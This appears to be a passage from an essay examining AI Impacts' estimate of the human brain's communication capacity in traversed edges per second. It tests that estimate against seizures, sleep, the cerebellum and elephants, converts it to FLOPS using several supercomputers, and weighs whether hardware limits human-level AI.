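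Models built in this way can now do much cognitive work. Public models can complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and they succeed half the time, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The models still have odd weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), the five best models correctly answered 96 to 98% of questions that people find easy, but only 86% when they had to be right every time on repeated and slightly altered versions.

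TEPS did little to predict this progress in AI. The price of TEPS on large graphs fell much more slowly than AI Impacts forecast. It had expected the price of brain-level TEPS to reach $100 an hour at some point between 2022 and 2029. AI did become very capable early in that period, but without the cheap hardware that was supposed to make it possible. The Graph500 record also didn't follow the models' progress. In March 2025, METR estimated that models could complete tasks about an hour long. The cluster that set the graph-search record that November was still in first place the following June, while the models kept improving.

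Training is one reason for the mismatch. AI Impacts' figure covers the hardware needed to run something like a brain, but developers have to train a system first. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that trained on about 5 million games of Go. A computer that ran as fast as a brain would need 30 years to go through 30 years of experience. Developers who wanted to try several designs would need much more hardware than the match implies.

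### Seizures, sleep and missing cerebellums

During a generalised seizure, neurons across the brain fire together and the person loses consciousness. If the average firing rate rose from 0.45 to 3 spikes per second, the brain would go from 108 trillion to 720 trillion TEPS. That is above AI Impacts' range, even though the person couldn't answer a simple question.

Deep sleep raises the same problem. Lennie notes that the brain uses less energy during sleep, which suggests less firing. But even if the firing rate fell by half, the brain would still run at 54 trillion TEPS, three times the low end of the range, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish deep sleep from concentrated thought.

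The metric can describe a supercomputer's hardware capacity, which stays the same even when the machine runs a useless program. A Graph500 score is the best result of programmers who tuned their software for one test. AI Impacts' figure for the brain is instead an average of what neurons actually do, so it doesn't measure the brain's capacity. At 100 spikes a second, a neuron fires more than 200 times as often as the mid-range average. A patch of cortex can therefore briefly do far more than its average suggests, though the whole brain can't.

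TEPS also doesn't measure what signals do when they arrive. If the strengths of all the synapses in a person's brain were shuffled while every neuron's firing rate stayed the same, the person would presumably lose every memory and skill, but the brain's TEPS wouldn't change.

The Dallas cluster is the opposite case, a machine with a brain-like score and no cognition. During its record run it only searched random graphs and recorded each vertex's parent. NVIDIA describes the score as a measure of how fast a system can "think", which overstates what that task involves. The example doesn't refute AI Impacts' argument, since the cluster can run other programs and the argument requires the right software. However, an engineer could design a chip that matches the brain's score but can only search graphs. No software would give it human-level cognition, so the argument also has to assume a general-purpose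 computer with enough arithmetic capacity and memory.

The cerebellum is a better case for the metric. It has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, but a very small number of people live without one. Carlsmith cites reports that the intelligence of some of these people is at most mildly affected, although they can have trouble with movement and some have severe cognitive impairments. Anyone who measured cognitive capacity by neuron count would expect its absence to be devastating.

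TEPS gives a more sensible answer because the cerebellum has few synapses for its number of neurons. If it has 5 trillion synapses, they contribute about 2 trillion TEPS at the mid-range firing rate, or 2% of the brain's total. At three spikes a second, the rate Howarth and colleagues assumed for its granule cells, the share would be 14%. Carlsmith warns against concluding that the cerebellum is dispensable, since tasks such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on it. But a loss of 2 to 14% fits the reports much better than one of 80%.

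Elephants are harder to rank. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found nearly 98% of them in the cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex has about twice the mass of a human's but a third as many neurons. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* predicts that synapse density is the same in all mammals, though the supporting measurements cover only a few species. On that assumption, an elephant's cortex has about twice as many synapses as a human's and would reach twice the TEPS if its neurons fired as often as a human's.

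But elephant neurons may well fire less than human ones. If each gets as much energy as a human neuron, as the results for rodents and primates might suggest, the elephant's cortex has a third as much energy as the human cortex. If each synapse-spike also uses the same energy, it would reach a third of the TEPS. Elephants could therefore be a counterexample to the metric or evidence for it, and only better measurements of their firing rates would settle which.

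### Converting TEPS into FLOPS

AI Impacts also used its estimate to work out how much arithmetic a brain might do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* compared eight supercomputers and found that they reached 1 to 2 GTEPS for each teraflop (10^12 FLOPS), with a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1.9. If brains have the same ratio, then

FLOPS = TEPS × 10^12 / (1.9 × 10^9)

which gives 0.9 × 10^16 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS. The page states the ratio as 1.7 in its main text but uses 1.9 in the calculation. With 1.7, the range would be 1.1 × 10^16 to 37.6 × 10^16, so the choice hardly matters.

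The ratio changes considerably with a more recent machine. Fugaku reached 442,000 teraflops on Linpack, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2025), and 204,068 GTEPS in the same month. That is 0.46 GTEPS per teraflop, about a quarter of the older median.

The Dallas cluster's arithmetic speed has to be estimated from a similar machine. TOP500 lists Shakti Cloud, an Indian cluster of H100s, at 84.31 petaflops. Its core count implies 252 nodes with eight H100s each, or about 42 teraflops per chip. Dividing the Dallas cluster's 50 GTEPS per chip by that figure gives a ratio of 1.2 GTEPS per teraflop. The table applies each ratio to AI Impacts' range for the brain, using the June 2025 graph scores for Fugaku, Aurora and Frontier.

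| Basis for the ratio | GTEPS per teraflop | Implied FLOPS of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Eight older supercomputers (median) | 1.9 | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| H100s (Dallas and Shakti Cloud) | 1.2 | 1.5 × 10^16 to 5.4 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 0.46 | 3.9 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Aurora | 0.069 | 2.6 × 10^17 to 9.3 × 10^18 |
| Frontier | 0.022 | 8.2 × 10^17 to 2.9 × 10^19 |

The low end of the first row and the high end of the last row differ by a factor of about 3,000. Most of that difference comes from the choice of computer, which is unrelated to brains.

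The ratio also changes with software. Fugaku's was 0.23 in 2020 and doubled by 2025 on the same hardware because its programmers improved the graph search. This halved the method's estimate of how much arithmetic a human brain does. The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Linpack uses high-precision numbers, but an H100 can do roughly 1,000 teraflops at the lower precision that AI models use, which would make its ratio 0.05 instead of 1.2.

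Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind such conversions with an analogy to two cooks. If Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's, and we know nothing else about either cook, the best guess is that his fillings are as good as hers too. Likewise, if a brain and a computer communicate equally well, the best guess is that they also compute equally well.

The guess is reasonable only when nothing else is known, but a good deal is known about brains and computers. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a single V100 on 300. Evolution had to build brains from slow, unreliable cells that grow inside a skull, while engineers choose the balance between arithmetic and communication to suit their customers. AI Impacts said it had not investigated how similar that ratio is likely to be in brains. The ratio varies so much among computers that the conversion adds almost nothing to the TEPS estimate.

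### The best case for the metric

The comparison is more useful for checking whether computers are far too weak for human-level AI. Estimates in FLOPS leave open the possibility that computers can do enough arithmetic but might move data too slowly to run a brain-like network. AI Impacts' estimate is fairly direct evidence against this, since computers are also within or near the brain's range on a test designed to expose slow communication.

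The result roughly agrees with estimates that use other methods. Grace compared when each estimate implied that hardware equivalent to a brain would cost $100 an hour. Moravec's estimate put the date before 2015, Kurzweil's at about 2019, and the TEPS estimate between 2022 and 2029. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures ranged from about then to some thirty years later, but they were for emulating a brain, which may take much more computing power than performing the same tasks. Grace concluded that "human-level" hardware was likely to arrive soon if it hadn't already.

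Carlsmith later reached a similar view by estimating how much arithmetic would be enough. He thought 10^15 FLOPS would probably be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. AI Impacts also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, whose comparisons of AI systems with parts of the brain suggested less than 10^15 FLOPS.

Another estimate of the brain's communication makes the shortfall look even smaller. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A single V100 exceeds both figures, since it can move about 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. By contrast, matching the brain's TEPS takes hundreds or thousands of H100s.

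The methods seem to disagree mainly because they count each spike a different number of times. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second and each spike carries 10 bits, they send about 10^11 bytes a second, which is Christiano's short-distance figure. TEPS counts the same spike at every synapse it reaches, about 2,400 times on average in the middle of AI Impacts' range. Christiano's method is closer to measuring the new information that neurons produce, while TEPS is closer to measuring the work of delivering it. Carlsmith had not vetted either estimate, but both imply that the necessary hardware already exists or nearly does.

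This conclusion can hold despite large errors. Suppose that accounting for skipped edges, small messages and everything else the comparison ignores raised the number of H100s needed to match the high end of the brain's range a hundredfold, from 12,800 to 1.3 million. That is less than a tenth of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates the world has deployed. Connecting so many chips in one fast network would be very difficult, but closing the gap would no longer require waiting decades for better processors.

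The brain may also be a wasteful model to copy. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a gaming graphics card would probably be enough for AI that thinks as well and as fast as a human. It estimates that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information, although it has 100 trillion synapses. If that is right, counting every spike at every synapse greatly overstates what a well-designed program would need. That would make TEPS a poor measure of the minimum hardware required, but it would strengthen the claim that hardware isn't the main obstacle.

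Memory is the most serious gap in this defence. Carlsmith calculated that storing at least 5 bits for each of the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, however fast each chip was. The number could be much lower if most synapses hold little useful information, but TEPS can't show whether they do.

The check was also more informative in 2015, when there was little direct evidence of what computers could do with good software. AI models can now prove long-standing conjectures and do days of skilled programming. This is stronger evidence that hardware isn't far short of the brain, and it doesn't depend on estimates of how often neurons fire.
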